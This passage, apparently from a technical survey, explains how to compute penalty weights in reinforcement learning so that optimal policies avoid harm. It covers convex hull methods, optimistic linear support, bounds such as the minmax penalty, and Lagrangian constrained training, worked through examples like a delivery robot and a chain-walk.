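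Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' 2022 paper also simplifies the last step, finding the smallest sufficient weight, by comparing the target only with the policy that has the next-highest ethical return on the envelope. This works because the target's line forms the last segment of the envelope, so the final corner is where it meets that neighbouring policy's line. The delivery robot's 8-point half-speed policy is not on the envelope, so its tie with the long route at λ = 1 is not a tipping point.

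### Convex hull value iteration

This computation depends on a complete list of the policies that are best for at least one weight. The 2021 method gets this list from convex hull value iteration, an algorithm that *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) introduced and proved correct.

Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state, the best return obtainable from there. At each update, it computes the value of each action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, then sets the state's value to the highest of these. When the reward has several components without fixed weights, the best return depends on the weights. Barrett and Narayanan's algorithm therefore stores a set of possible returns for each state, each with one number per component. At each update, it adds the immediate rewards for each action to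 the discounted returns from the next state, pools the results for all the actions and keeps only those that are best for some choice of weights.

At the entrance to the walkway, the robot with the 8-point half-speed option can choose full speed, with 10 points and 2 units of harm, or half speed, with 8 points and 1 unit. Full speed is better for λ below 2 and half speed for λ above 2, so the algorithm keeps both in its set. It would need to know λ already to keep only one. One step earlier, at the junction, the robot can also take the long route. With that option in the set, half speed is no longer best at any λ, so the algorithm drops it.

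Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues estimate that finding the hull takes about n log n times as much computation as ordinary value iteration, where n is the number of policies on the hull. They reduce this by computing only the part of the hull that is optimal for positive values of w.

### Optimistic linear support

Optimistic linear support, which Diederik Roijers and colleagues developed, finds the same policies by repeatedly running an ordinary, unmodified solver to get the best policy at a single weight. After each run, it calculates where the lines for the policies found so far cross and tries the weight at one of those crossings next.

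In the Public Civility Game, the solver first runs at the two extreme weights. It returns the unethical policy at w = 0, and the ethical policy when only the ethical reward counts and task return breaks ties. The two policies' lines cross where 4.67 − 10w = 0.59 + 2.4w, which gives w ≈ 0.33 and a score of 1.38 for both. Solving at that weight returns a third policy, the norm-abiding one, which scores 2.27. Its line crosses the other two at w = 0.24 and w = 0.7, and solving at those weights finds no better policy.

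| Solve | Weight w | Best policy | Its score | Best score among policies already known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Unethical | 4.67 | none known |
| 2 | Ethical reward only | Ethical | 2.4 | −10 |
| 3 | 0.33 | Norm-abiding | 2.27 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 0.24 | Nothing better | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| 5 | 0.7 | Nothing better | 2.27 | 2.27 |

The last two solves are necessary because, after the third, the known scores did not rule out an undiscovered policy that scored up to 2.92 at w = 0.24 or 3.16 at w = 0.7. They are also enough, because a straight line that is above another anywhere between two points must be above it at one of those points. A policy that doesn't beat the known policies at any corner therefore can't beat them in between. The algorithm is called "optimistic" because, when it has several corners to choose from, it assumes that the undiscovered policy at each one is as good as the earlier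 results allow, and tries the corner with the largest possible gain.

With two objectives, the method needs one solve for each policy on the hull and one for each corner, five in total here. A sweep of five evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1 would also need five solves, but would locate each switch only to within 0.25. This comparison assumes an exact solver. If the solver is a training run that gets stuck, a corner can look confirmed because the run failed to find the better policy.

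### Several values at once

Designers often want to weight more than one kind of harm. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) let the designer rank several values, such as safety first, then comfort, then reaching the destination. The target policy does best on the top value, with ties broken by the next value, and so on. They prove that, in a finite environment, every such ranking has positive weights that make its target policy optimal.

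With two or more free weights, a tipping point becomes a boundary made up of many combinations of weights, since a higher weight on safety may allow a lower weight on comfort. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues choose among these combinations with a linear program, a standard method for minimising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Their program minimises the target policy's total score while requiring that score to exceed the score of every other policy on the hull by a small amount.

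The example is a simulated car that can run into pedestrians or drive over bumpy ground. The convex hull contains 14 policies. The policy that considers only the trip has returns of 10 for the task, −20 for comfort and −7.5 for safety, while the target policy has returns of 6, 0 and 0. With the task weight fixed at 1, the program returned weights of 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. Safety ranks above comfort but has the smaller weight because the weights only have to make the target policy score highest, not reflect the ranking.

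These weights are sufficient, but the program does not guarantee that they are the smallest. The target has no comfort or safety penalties, so its total score is 6 whatever the weights on those penalties are. Every sufficient combination therefore gives the same value for the quantity the program minimises. This happens whenever the target causes no harm, which is the case a safety designer cares about most. Minimising the sum of the weights instead would avoid this problem.

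Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also measured the computing cost, using randomly generated grids in which each objective adds a dimension. These are their average times for grids with seven cells per side, on a 12-core machine:

| Objectives | States | Time to compute the hull | Time to solve for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 5.8 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
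| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes | 0.004 seconds |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours | 0.006 seconds |

Finding the policies takes nearly all the computing time. If a designer changes the ranking of the values, only the remaining steps, such as solving for the weights, need repeating. The times in the table grow partly because each added objective multiplies the number of states by seven. From four objectives to seven, the total time rises about 3,000-fold, but the time per state rises only about ninefold. Of the 64 combinations of grid size and number of objectives tested, 13 took more than ten hours. Penalty bounds that need no list of policies avoid this long computation but give a less precise answer.

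### Several agents and approximate search

When several agents share an environment, one agent's tipping point depends on what the others do. A designer can hold the others' policies fixed, compute the weight one agent needs, repeat this for each agent and use the largest result. The calculation still needs a small environment. Mayoral-Macau (2025), in *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments*, explains that the exact method could handle an apple-gathering game only after its designers had shrunk it to a 3-by-4 grid with two agents.

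*An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) studies a version with five agents and more than 10⁶⁴ states, too many to list. Each agent needs 40 apples to survive. Efficient agents pick up an apple on 85% of attempts and inefficient ones on 15%, so the inefficient ones depend on donations to a shared box. Agents gain ethical reward for donating surplus apples and lose it for taking from the box when they already have enough.

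Their method trains neural networks instead of calculating the tipping point exactly. They first train a reference policy with an algorithm that always puts the ethical reward ahead of the task. They then run a binary search on w, training agents at the midpoint of the current range and checking whether their combined ethical return is within 4 of the reference policy's. If it is, the search continues in the lower half of the range. Otherwise, it continues in the upper half.

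Six steps narrowed the range for the weight w from 0–10 to 2.34–2.5 when two of the five agents were efficient, and to 1.56–1.72 when four were. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues used the upper end of each range, which is at most 1.07 times the tipping point in the first case and 1.10 times in the second. When new agents were trained with these weights, all five survived in 100% of games in the first case and 98% in the second, compared with 10% and 66% with w = 0.

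These numbers mark where the combined ethical return crosses a set limit, not where the optimal policy changes. The reference policies have combined ethical returns of about 40 and 29, so a tolerance of 4 accepts agents that fall up to 10% or 14% short. The combined return can also hide losses to individual agents. In the game with four efficient agents, the inefficient agent's task return was −18.1 at the chosen weight, compared with −7.9 under the reference policy, even though the combined ethical return was slightly higher.

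The binary search also assumes that every weight above some point works and every weight below it fails. This holds for a single perfectly optimised agent, because its ethical return never falls as w rises. The proof does not cover imperfect training or multiple agents, which may settle into different stable arrangements at the same weight. If each weight is tested with only one run, one unlucky failure can send the search into the wrong half of the range.

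Even so, the approach requires a lot of computation. Each environment took seven training runs, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues put the total at 420 million simulated steps. They propose using optimistic linear support to find the weight in fewer runs.

### Estimates from a single training run

A designer may be able to get a rough tipping point from one run by keeping the reward components separate. Many algorithms learn a single estimate of each action's value. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) instead train one estimate for each component and add them up using the reward weights to get the total. The weights do not affect what each estimate predicts, so a designer can rescore the current policy under any weights without retraining it.

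MacGlashan and colleagues use the estimates to diagnose problems in training, but the same estimates can also be used to find the penalty at which two routes tie. Suppose the delivery robot has trained with no penalty. At the junction, it estimates that the walkway earns 3 points more than the long route and causes 2 more units of harm. The routes therefore tie at a penalty of 3/2 = 1.5 points per unit of harm, which is the tipping point of the original two-route problem.

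Adding the 9-point half-speed option replaces that tipping point with two, at λ = 1 and λ = 2. But the estimates at the junction stay the same, because they are based on what the current policy would do after each action, and the current policy always drives at full speed. A designer who trusted the estimate and set λ = 1.6 would expect no harm, but the best policy at that weight is to drive at half speed, which causes 1 unit of harm.

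A policy in a finite environment is optimal if no change of action in any single state would improve its score. A designer with exact component values for every state and action could therefore calculate the full range of weights over which the current policy stays optimal. By the robot's values on the walkway itself, slowing down gives up 1 point and avoids 1 unit of harm, so full speed stops being best at λ = 1. The designer could not tell from these values that the harm continues until λ = 2, because that depends on which policy becomes optimal next. To find out, they would have to train again at a weight just above 1 and repeat the calculation.

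Trained estimates are also least reliable for actions the agent rarely takes, and a tipping point depends on those actions. A robot that has learned to take the long route may hardly ever have entered the walkway, so its estimates of the points and harm there could be little more than guesses. Even in Ant, a standard test environment with a simulated four-legged robot, MacGlashan and colleagues found that rare early endings of an episode caused large errors in the estimates, and one version of their algorithm performed worse than all the others they tested.

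They also measure a component's influence, roughly how much the agent's next action would change if that component were removed. A component can have a large value but almost no influence if its value is nearly the same for every action. In one run of a simulated two-legged walker, the penalty for falling outweighed the reward for moving forward only twice, when the robot was about to fall into a pit and later when it got stuck at an obstacle. A designer could use this measure to find the few states where changing a weight is most likely to change the decision, and check the component estimates there first.

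## How large must a penalty be to make harm unprofitable?

Exact methods need a list of the best policies, which nobody has for a large environment. But a designer may know a few rough facts, such as the range of rewards per step and how soon a mistake leads to an accident, and these can be enough to calculate a sufficient penalty. A harmful policy and a harmless one score equally when the penalty equals the harmful policy's extra task return divided by its extra harm. Dividing the largest extra return any harmful policy could earn by the least extra harm one could cause therefore gives a number at least as high as every such tipping point, and any penalty above it is sufficient. This penalty may be far larger than necessary, because the policy with the largest extra return may not be the one with the least extra harm.

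Most work on such bounds treats harm as a single failure, such as a robot falling over. If each failure counts as one unit of harm, the penalty for a failure equals the penalty coefficient λ.

### A bound from the time to failure

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) considers an agent that must never enter certain unsafe states. Some other states are not unsafe themselves but make failure unavoidable, such as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to stop in time. The agent can keep collecting rewards until the crash, so the penalty must outweigh those rewards.

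Suppose that the reward per step lies between r_min and r_max, and that a failure follows at most H steps after an unsafe action, counting that action as the first step. After a failure, the agent receives −C on every step for ever. At best, the unsafe action earns r_max for H steps before the penalties start, so its return is at most

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H]/(1 − γ).

At worst, a safe action leads to r_min on every step, which gives a return of

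r_min/(1 − γ).

The safe action is certain to be better if the second expression exceeds the first, which means

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

The table applies this formula to rewards between 0 and 1. The last column converts the endless series of penalties into a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) at the moment of failure.

| Discount factor γ | Steps to failure H | Sufficient penalty per step | Equivalent single penalty |
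|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 151 | 15,100 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 37,600 | 376,000 |

The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay because a penalty H steps away counts only γ^H as much as an immediate one. (Thomas and colleagues define H from the state after the unsafe action. On that definition their proof misses one step, and the first row should be 0.12.)

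The sufficient penalty depends on the level of the rewards as well as their range. If a designer subtracts 1 from every reward to make the agent hurry, the sufficient penalty rises by 1, so the first row becomes 1.11. The agent can now lose a point per step while staying safe, and failure has to be worse than that.

For many tasks the bound is much higher than necessary. If the unsafe action earns 1 per step for ten steps and the best safe policy earns 0.5 per step indefinitely, no penalty is needed, because failure ends the rewards and that loss already makes the unsafe action unprofitable. With γ = 0.99, the same holds whenever the safe policy earns more than about 0.096 per step. The full penalty of 0.11 is necessary only if the safe policy earns nothing.

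The proof also assumes that each action has one certain outcome, failure is permanent, and the agent optimises exactly. The designer must be able to recognise a failure, but need not know which earlier states make it unavoidable. A single finite H must also cover every such state.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to environments with random outcomes. Let p be the highest risk of failure that a safe action may carry, and q the lowest probability that an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps. Their derivation works only if qγ^H is greater than p. This condition can hold if the gap in risk between safe and unsafe actions is wide, although they also remark that q can't exceed p, which would rule it out. If safe actions carry a risk of at most 5% and unsafe ones lead to failure within ten steps at least half the time, the formula gives a penalty of 1.36 per step for γ = 0.99,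 about 13 times the figure without randomness.

Their algorithm recalculates C during training from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. They tested it on four simulated robots, with γ = 0.99, H = 10 and five seeds. It earned returns similar to or better than those of several other safe learning methods, with far fewer violations. The theorem does not cover these agents, because it assumes that the agent plans for the worst outcome its model of the environment allows. The tested algorithm averages over several models instead, because planning for the worst outcome made the agent too cautious to explore.

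*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) adapts the comparison to agents that learn from recorded data. It takes the smallest and largest rewards from the steps leading up to the failure, not from the whole environment. A narrower range of rewards gives a smaller bound on the penalty.

### Safe value functions

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general proof that a sufficient finite penalty exists. The proof applies the penalty once, at the moment of failure, and again assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes and that unavoidable failures happen within some maximum time. Above some finite penalty, every optimal policy avoids failure whenever it can and earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

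Larger penalties preserve both properties, because raising the penalty lowers only the scores of policies that fail.

Massiani and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient penalty, but its inputs are hard to obtain: the longest possible time to failure, the highest reward available once failure is unavoidable, and the lowest value of any state from which the agent can still stay safe. The formula usually gives only an upper bound on the smallest sufficient penalty, which is often impossible to compute.

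The formula is exact in one simple example. A robot at the edge of a shelf can either drive to the far end, which takes 5 seconds and loses it 1 point per second, or drive off the edge. It earns 1 point per second while falling, then breaks when it hits the ground. Future rewards are discounted continuously, so a reward one second away counts for 37% of its full value. To make driving off the edge worse than driving to the far end, the penalty for breaking must exceed 4.4 points if the fall lasts 1 second and 295 points if it lasts 5 seconds.

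Applying the penalty earlier greatly reduces how large it must be. If the designer penalises the robot for leaving the shelf instead of for hitting the ground, penalties just above 1.6 and 2.0 are enough for the two falls. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earliest event that makes failure unavoidable, if the designer can identify it.

Making the robot more patient can either lower or raise the required penalty. Let τ be the time over which a reward's weight falls to 37%. The figures above used τ = 1 second. For the 1-second fall, the required penalty is 59 at τ = 0.2 seconds, 4.3 at 2 seconds and 5.4 at 10 seconds. A more patient robot gives more weight to the delayed penalty, but also to the reward it loses by driving to safety.

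A second example shows how much depends on the task reward. A simulated satellite can fire a thruster towards or away from a planet, and it fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. Massiani and colleagues computed the required penalty for three rewards, all with a discount factor of 0.6:

| Task reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point for resting at the target position | none |
| 1 point for being near the target, at any speed | 111 |
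| Deductions for high speed and for using the thruster | 136 |

The first reward needs no penalty because the satellite can reach the target from any state in which failure is avoidable, and it gets no reward for failing. The second also rewards a satellite that is passing the target too fast to stop. The third takes points from a satellite that is manoeuvring out of danger. Both mistakes make failure relatively more attractive, so they require penalties about a hundred times as large as the rewards. A designer who corrected the reward could use a far smaller penalty.

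All these results apply to a policy that can choose its action in each state independently. In a neural network, changing the action in one state usually changes it in others too, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is always enough for such a policy.

### The minmax penalty

The bounds so far depend on the discount factor. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) work without discounting, in environments where every attempt eventually ends in a safe or an unsafe state. They call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, even if that minimum is above zero. They want a penalty that makes the optimal policy safe for any task rewards within a known range.

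Their formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest average time an attempt can take, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. The controllability K (C in their notation) measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. For each pair of policies, it takes the largest difference, over all starting states, between their probabilities of ending safely. K is the smallest of these differences over all the pairs. They call the result the minmax penalty:

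minmax penalty = (r_max − r_min) × D/K.

If −r_min is larger than this, they use −r_min instead.

The formula has the same form as the earlier ratio. A less safe policy can collect at most about (r_max − r_min)D more in task rewards, if the range of rewards includes zero. It also raises the probability of failure by at least K from some starting state. Dividing the largest gain by the smallest increase in risk gives a penalty that outweighs any such gain.

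Taken literally, the definition of K fails when two different policies are equally safe, for instance because they follow two safe routes to the same goal. The smallest difference in safety is then zero, and the formula gives no finite answer. K therefore has to be the smallest difference between policies that are not equally safe. Nangue Tasse and colleagues in effect use this definition in their main example, where they ignore choices that don't affect the outcome.

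That example is the chain-walk, which has a start, a middle state, a goal and an unsafe state. At the start, one action normally leads to the middle state, from which the agent normally moves to the goal, and the other action normally leads to the unsafe state. With probability p, an action at the start has the other action's effect. An agent in the middle state also has probability p of staying there for another step. Each step subtracts 1 point, except a step into the unsafe state, which subtracts the penalty instead.

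If p is 0, there is no randomness. The two-step route to the goal loses 2 points and the unsafe route loses only the penalty, so the two score the same when the penalty is 2. The formula also gives 2, since r_max − r_min = 1, D = 2 and K = 1.

### Does every weaker penalty fail?

Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that a penalty larger than the minmax penalty always makes the optimal policy safe. They also claim, incorrectly, that a smaller one always makes it unsafe.

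The second claim fails in an environment with a single decision, where the safe action ends the attempt with 1 point and the unsafe one ends it with 0 points before any penalty. Here r_max − r_min, D and K are all 1, so the minmax penalty is 1. According to the claim, a penalty of 0.5 must then produce an unsafe policy. But with that penalty the safe action scores 1 and the unsafe one −0.5, so an optimal agent chooses the safe action, as it would with no penalty.

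The claim also fails in the chain-walk itself. With p = 0.4, the safer action ends in failure 40% of the time and the other action 60% of the time, so K is 0.2. D is still 2, so the minmax penalty is 10. The two actions differ only in how often they lead to the middle state or the unsafe one. An agent that goes through the middle state loses 1 point on the first step and an average of 1/0.6 = 1.67 points after that. The actions therefore tie at a penalty of 2.67, and any penalty between 2.67 and 10 makes the safer action optimal even though it is below the supposed minimum.

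Nangue Tasse and colleagues' results agree with this calculation. They found that a penalty based on controllability alone, which is 5 in this case, was enough to produce safe optimal policies when p was close to 0.5.

The formula gives a penalty large enough for the worst case over many possible tasks, and a particular task can need a much smaller one. Even for the worst case, the formula gives a larger penalty than necessary. With p = 0.4, a penalty of just over 4.7 would be enough for every set of task rewards between −1 and 0.

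Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) are more careful in *ROSARL*, a later poster on the same work. They define the minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe for all task rewards, and use diameter and controllability to bound it from above and below. They also state that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case.

*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule in practice. The agent tracks its highest and lowest estimates of any state's value and uses the difference as the penalty. This adds no settings for the designer to tune and can be combined with any base learning algorithm. The paper reports that agents learned safe policies this way in simulated control tasks with many continuous variables.

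The 2023 paper tested essentially the same rule on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching any hazard, where each collision ended the attempt. Over ten seeds, the rule led to a much lower failure rate than either the same algorithm with a fixed penalty of 1 or two methods that constrain the cost, but it also earned lower returns. In a simpler task with one large hazard, random disturbances to the robot's actions had little effect on its failure rate.

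The rule is not a reliable substitute for the formula. It leaves out controllability, which can be far below 1 when outcomes are uncertain. It also uses the agent's value estimates so far, whereas the formula needs the worst value any policy could have. In the chain-walk with p = 0 and a starting penalty of 1, an agent that always enters the unsafe state estimates values between −1 and 0. The rule therefore leaves the penalty at 1, although any penalty below 2 is too small. Exploration can lower the estimates and raise the penalty, but the rule does not guarantee that this will happen in time.

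### A simpler rule with a weaker guarantee

A designer who knows neither the diameter nor the time to failure can use a rule from Zhou, Raman and colleagues, in *Tiered Reward*. They divide an environment into goals, obstacles and ordinary background states, with goals and obstacles ending the task. The rule is

obstacle reward < background reward/(1 − γ) < goal reward.

The middle term is the return from moving through background states forever. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 0.1 per step, this return is −1, so hitting an obstacle must be worth less than −1 and reaching the goal must be worth more than −1.

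The rule works in any environment of this kind, but it guarantees less than the other bounds. It ensures only that no other policy is better at both reaching goals early and staying off obstacles. A policy that accepts a high risk of hitting an obstacle in order to reach the goal sooner can satisfy this condition.

A reward can easily fail to provide even this weaker guarantee. Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 random rewards for a small grid with a patch of lava. All of them ranked lava below the background and the background below the goal, yet 90.5% led to a policy that some other policy beat on this two-part comparison. Since the ranking was always right, the failures came from the sizes of the rewards.

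### What very large penalties do to learning

A designer who can't find the smallest sufficient penalty could choose an enormous one instead. Massiani and colleagues' theorem supports this for optimal policies when failure is avoidable, but that support doesn't extend to training.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained agents in a grid world with a goal, a wall and a square of lava, varying the reward for entering the lava from −5 to 0. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a random action replaced its chosen action on a quarter of its steps. They trained agents for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 70 runs. Small penalties led to unsafe policies whose episodes often ended early in the lava, while large penalties led to safer policies that took longer to learn. The penalty from their automatic rule gave a good balance between safety and learning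 speed.

In a related experiment with deterministic and more random versions of the grid, the rule produced larger penalties as randomness increased. Failures also became more common, because the agent started next to the lava and could slip into it whichever action it chose, and a higher penalty can't remove that risk.

Thomas and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fixed C by hand instead of calculating it. Larger values led to substantially fewer violations during training, but the agents' returns rose more slowly.

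Random failures help explain the slowdown. Suppose an agent still fails in 1% of its attempts because it is exploring. Those failures give its score a standard deviation of about 1 point if the penalty is 10, and about 100 points if the penalty is 1,000. Measuring the average score to within about 1 point then takes roughly 10,000 attempts instead of one. This noise hides small differences in task performance until the agent has almost stopped failing.

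Rescaling the rewards does not solve the problem. Many algorithms for neural networks work best with rewards in a narrow range, so designers shrink the whole scale to fit the largest penalty. Zhou and colleagues used rewards with many levels, each far larger in size than the next. Scaling them to between −1 and 0 pushed the better levels so close to zero that the agent could hardly tell them apart. In one of three navigation tasks, learning got steadily worse as the number of levels rose above five.

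Massiani and colleagues therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, even though their theorem permits any larger one. Choosing that penalty is difficult because the available formulas tend to overshoot it. In the chain-walk with p = 0.4, the minmax penalty is almost four times the tipping point. Using it would be safe in theory, but the agent would take longer to train.

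### When no finite penalty is enough

Some harm is unavoidable in the chain-walk with p = 0.4, where even the safest policy fails 40% of the time. A penalty can make that policy the highest-reward one, but it can't reduce failures below 40%.

Raising the penalty also has a downside in such cases. Even the safest policy sometimes incurs the penalty, so its score falls as the penalty rises. Suppose the delivery robot can turn down a shift for 0 points, or accept it for 7 points and a 1% risk of a collision. It will accept if the penalty is below 700 and refuse if it is higher. If a designer set the penalty at 1,000 as a precaution, the robot would refuse every shift. Massiani and colleagues likewise expect penalties to distort the optimal policy when failure can't be ruled out, and suggest limiting the risk directly instead.

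Every penalty can also be too small when the options are endless, as they were for the robot that could choose any amount of harm, because the gain need not shrink along with the harm. For example, a robot might have an endless series of shortcuts that each earn 3 points more than the long route, with the nth causing 2/n units of counted harm. The nth shortcut ties with the long route at a penalty of 1.5n per unit, so whatever penalty the designer chooses, some later shortcut still beats the long route.

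Discounting can create such a series even if every failure is equally serious. Each step by which an agent postpones a failure multiplies the discounted penalty by γ, while the agent keeps the rewards it has already earned. In the table above, the sufficient penalty per step rose from 0.11 to 151 as the delay grew from 10 steps to 500. The bound grows without limit if the delay can, which is why Thomas and colleagues and Massiani and colleagues both assume a maximum time to failure.

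A penalty can also be too small because of the units used to measure harm, as in the rescaled version of the Public Civility Game. A proportionally larger coefficient fixes this. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports the same effect on a grid with holes, where the experimenters needed a larger coefficient to get similar results after they reduced the harm counted for falling into a hole to 2.

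Randomness that the designer builds into the policy also prevents complete safety. With an entropy bonus, the optimal policy gives every action some probability, including the fatal ones. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove that a finite penalty can push the probability of each fatal action below any chosen level, but never to zero. When the penalty exceeds another finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is safe, so a designer can train with the bonus and then have the finished agent always take its most likely action.

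A KL term has a similar effect, and its formula gives the penalty needed for each reduction in risk. For the delivery robot with two routes and a KL coefficient β of 1, each further tenfold cut in how often it takes the walkway requires raising the penalty by about 1.15, so a finite penalty can make the risk very low but not zero. Doubling β doubles each of these increases. In the 2025 paper's simulations, Massiani and colleagues likewise found that a strong enough entropy bonus overcame any fixed penalty, so the penalty has to grow with the bonus.

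If even a tiny probability of failure is unacceptable, a designer can block dangerous actions instead of penalising them. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* describes zero tolerance as a limiting case in which the permitted cost is zero or the penalty is infinite. Its method places a filter between the agent and its environment that replaces any action from which failure might become unavoidable. The paper proves that, with a perfect filter, an agent can approach the return of the best policy that never fails, without ever failing during training. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty, but the filter must identify every dangerous action and leave every safe one alone. The smallest sufficient penalty is so hard to compute because it requires knowing when failure becomes unavoidable, and the filter requires much of the same knowledge.

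## Does setting a constraint remove the need to choose a weight?

A designer who knows how much harm is acceptable, but not which penalty leads to it, can state the limit directly. The problem then becomes

maximise task return, subject to harm cost ≤ d,

where d is the cost budget. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, provide simulated robot tasks of this kind, in which a robot incurs cost by touching obstacles, entering hazard areas or moving fast. The designer no longer picks a weight, but the most common training methods still use one. They enforce the budget by adjusting a penalty coefficient during training, and the coefficient they need often lies exactly on a tipping point.

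### The multiplier as an exchange rate

The usual approach combines the return and the budget in one expression, the Lagrangian:

R − λ(C − d).

The budget d is a constant, so at any fixed λ the policy that maximises this expression also maximises R − λC. Here λ is called a Lagrange multiplier, and it is a penalty coefficient that the training method sets instead of the designer.

Suppose the delivery robot with two routes has a budget of 0.5 units of harm per shift, on average. Always taking the walkway causes 2 units per shift, which exceeds the budget, and always taking the long route causes none. If the robot takes the walkway on a share p of its shifts, it earns an average of 7 + 3p points and causes an average of 2p units of harm per shift. Within the budget, it earns the most when p is a quarter, which gives 7.75 points.

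Raising the budget by 0.1 would allow the walkway on another 5% of shifts and add 0.15 points, or 1.5 points per unit of harm. The multiplier at the optimum equals this rate, which is also the tipping point, because a mixture of two routes can have the highest total score only if both routes have the same total score.

The exchange rate depends on the budget. With the 9-point half-speed option added, the robot's best choices are:

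| Budget d | Best policy | Task return | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Long route and half speed, equally often | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | Half speed always | 9 | anything from 1 to 2 |
| 1.5 | Half speed and full speed, equally often | 9.5 | 1 |
| 2.5 | Full speed always | 10 | 0 |

Extra budget adds less return as the budget grows, and none once the budget no longer limits the robot. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the best return is, in general, a concave function of the budget, so an extra unit never adds more than the one before. A budget of exactly 1 is a convenient case because any fixed weight between 1 and 2 would produce the same policy. At budgets of 0.5 and 1.5, the optimum is a mixture of policies, and the multiplier must equal a weight at which the best policy switches.

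### Why the best weight may not identify the best policy

The Lagrangian also gives a limit on what any policy within the budget can earn. For such a policy C − d is zero or negative, so its Lagrangian score is at least its task return. The highest Lagrangian score at any λ is therefore at least as high as the best return within the budget. For the two-route robot with a budget of 0.5, these limits are:

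| λ | Walkway: 10 − 1.5λ | Long route: 7 + 0.5λ | Limit on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| 1.5 | 7.75 | 7.75 | 7.75 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

The lowest limit is 7.75, which equals the return of the best mixture. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest limit and the best achievable return, so here it is zero. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning in general, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy meets every constraint by some margin.

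Their proof describes a policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action. For any weighted average of two such patterns, some policy can produce it, and that policy's return and harm are the same weighted averages of the original two policies' returns and harms. This step relies on randomised policies. If the robot always had to choose the same option, the version with an 8-point half-speed option and a budget of 1 could earn at most 8 points, but the lowest Lagrangian limit would be 8.5. The constraint would then select a moderate policy that no weight can, and a method based on the Lagrangian would not find it.

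For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues show that the duality gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures the network's error in imitating an arbitrary policy. They conclude that varying the weights produces the same Pareto frontier as varying the budgets.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) seem to contradict this in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They show that no weighted reward can solve a monitoring task in which an agent moves between a base and two regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it can only move to one of the regions, and from a region it can only stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

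Suppose the agent earns 1 point per step at the base, λ₁ points per step in the first region and λ₂ in the second. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the best policy stays in the first region forever. If both weights equal 1, every step earns the same, so every policy, including the right one, is optimal.

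The two results are compatible because one concerns the best score and the other which policies achieve it within the constraints. At weights of 1 and 1, the highest Lagrangian score equals the best return within the constraints, so the duality gap is zero, as the theorem requires. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every policy that solves the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at the best multiplier, but policies that break the constraints can maximise it too. For the delivery robot at λ = 1.5, always taking the walkway gets the same score as the mixture that keeps to the budget.

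They also give a reason to expect such ties to be common. A weighted reward always has at least one deterministic optimal policy, but often only a randomised policy can solve a constrained problem. In those cases, some deterministic policy must tie with the randomised one at the best multiplier.

Adding a KL term to the objective breaks the tie, because each λ then has a single best policy. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) studies a constrained problem for language models with such a term. For the delivery robot with even starting odds, the KL formula gives the wanted 25% share at λ = 1.5 + 0.55β, where β is the KL coefficient. This makes λ 2.05 for β = 1 and 1.555 for β = 0.1. A fixed weight can therefore produce the mixture, but for small β it has to be very accurate, because the share falls steeply near the tipping point.

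### How gradient updates circle the tipping point

Training methods usually find the multiplier by trial and error. After each round of training, they compare the measured harm with the budget and apply the update

new λ = max(0, λ + η(C − d)),

where η (eta) is a step size. Harm above the budget raises the multiplier, and harm below it lowers the multiplier. This is gradient descent on the Lagrangian limit from the table above, so it heads for the λ with the lowest limit.

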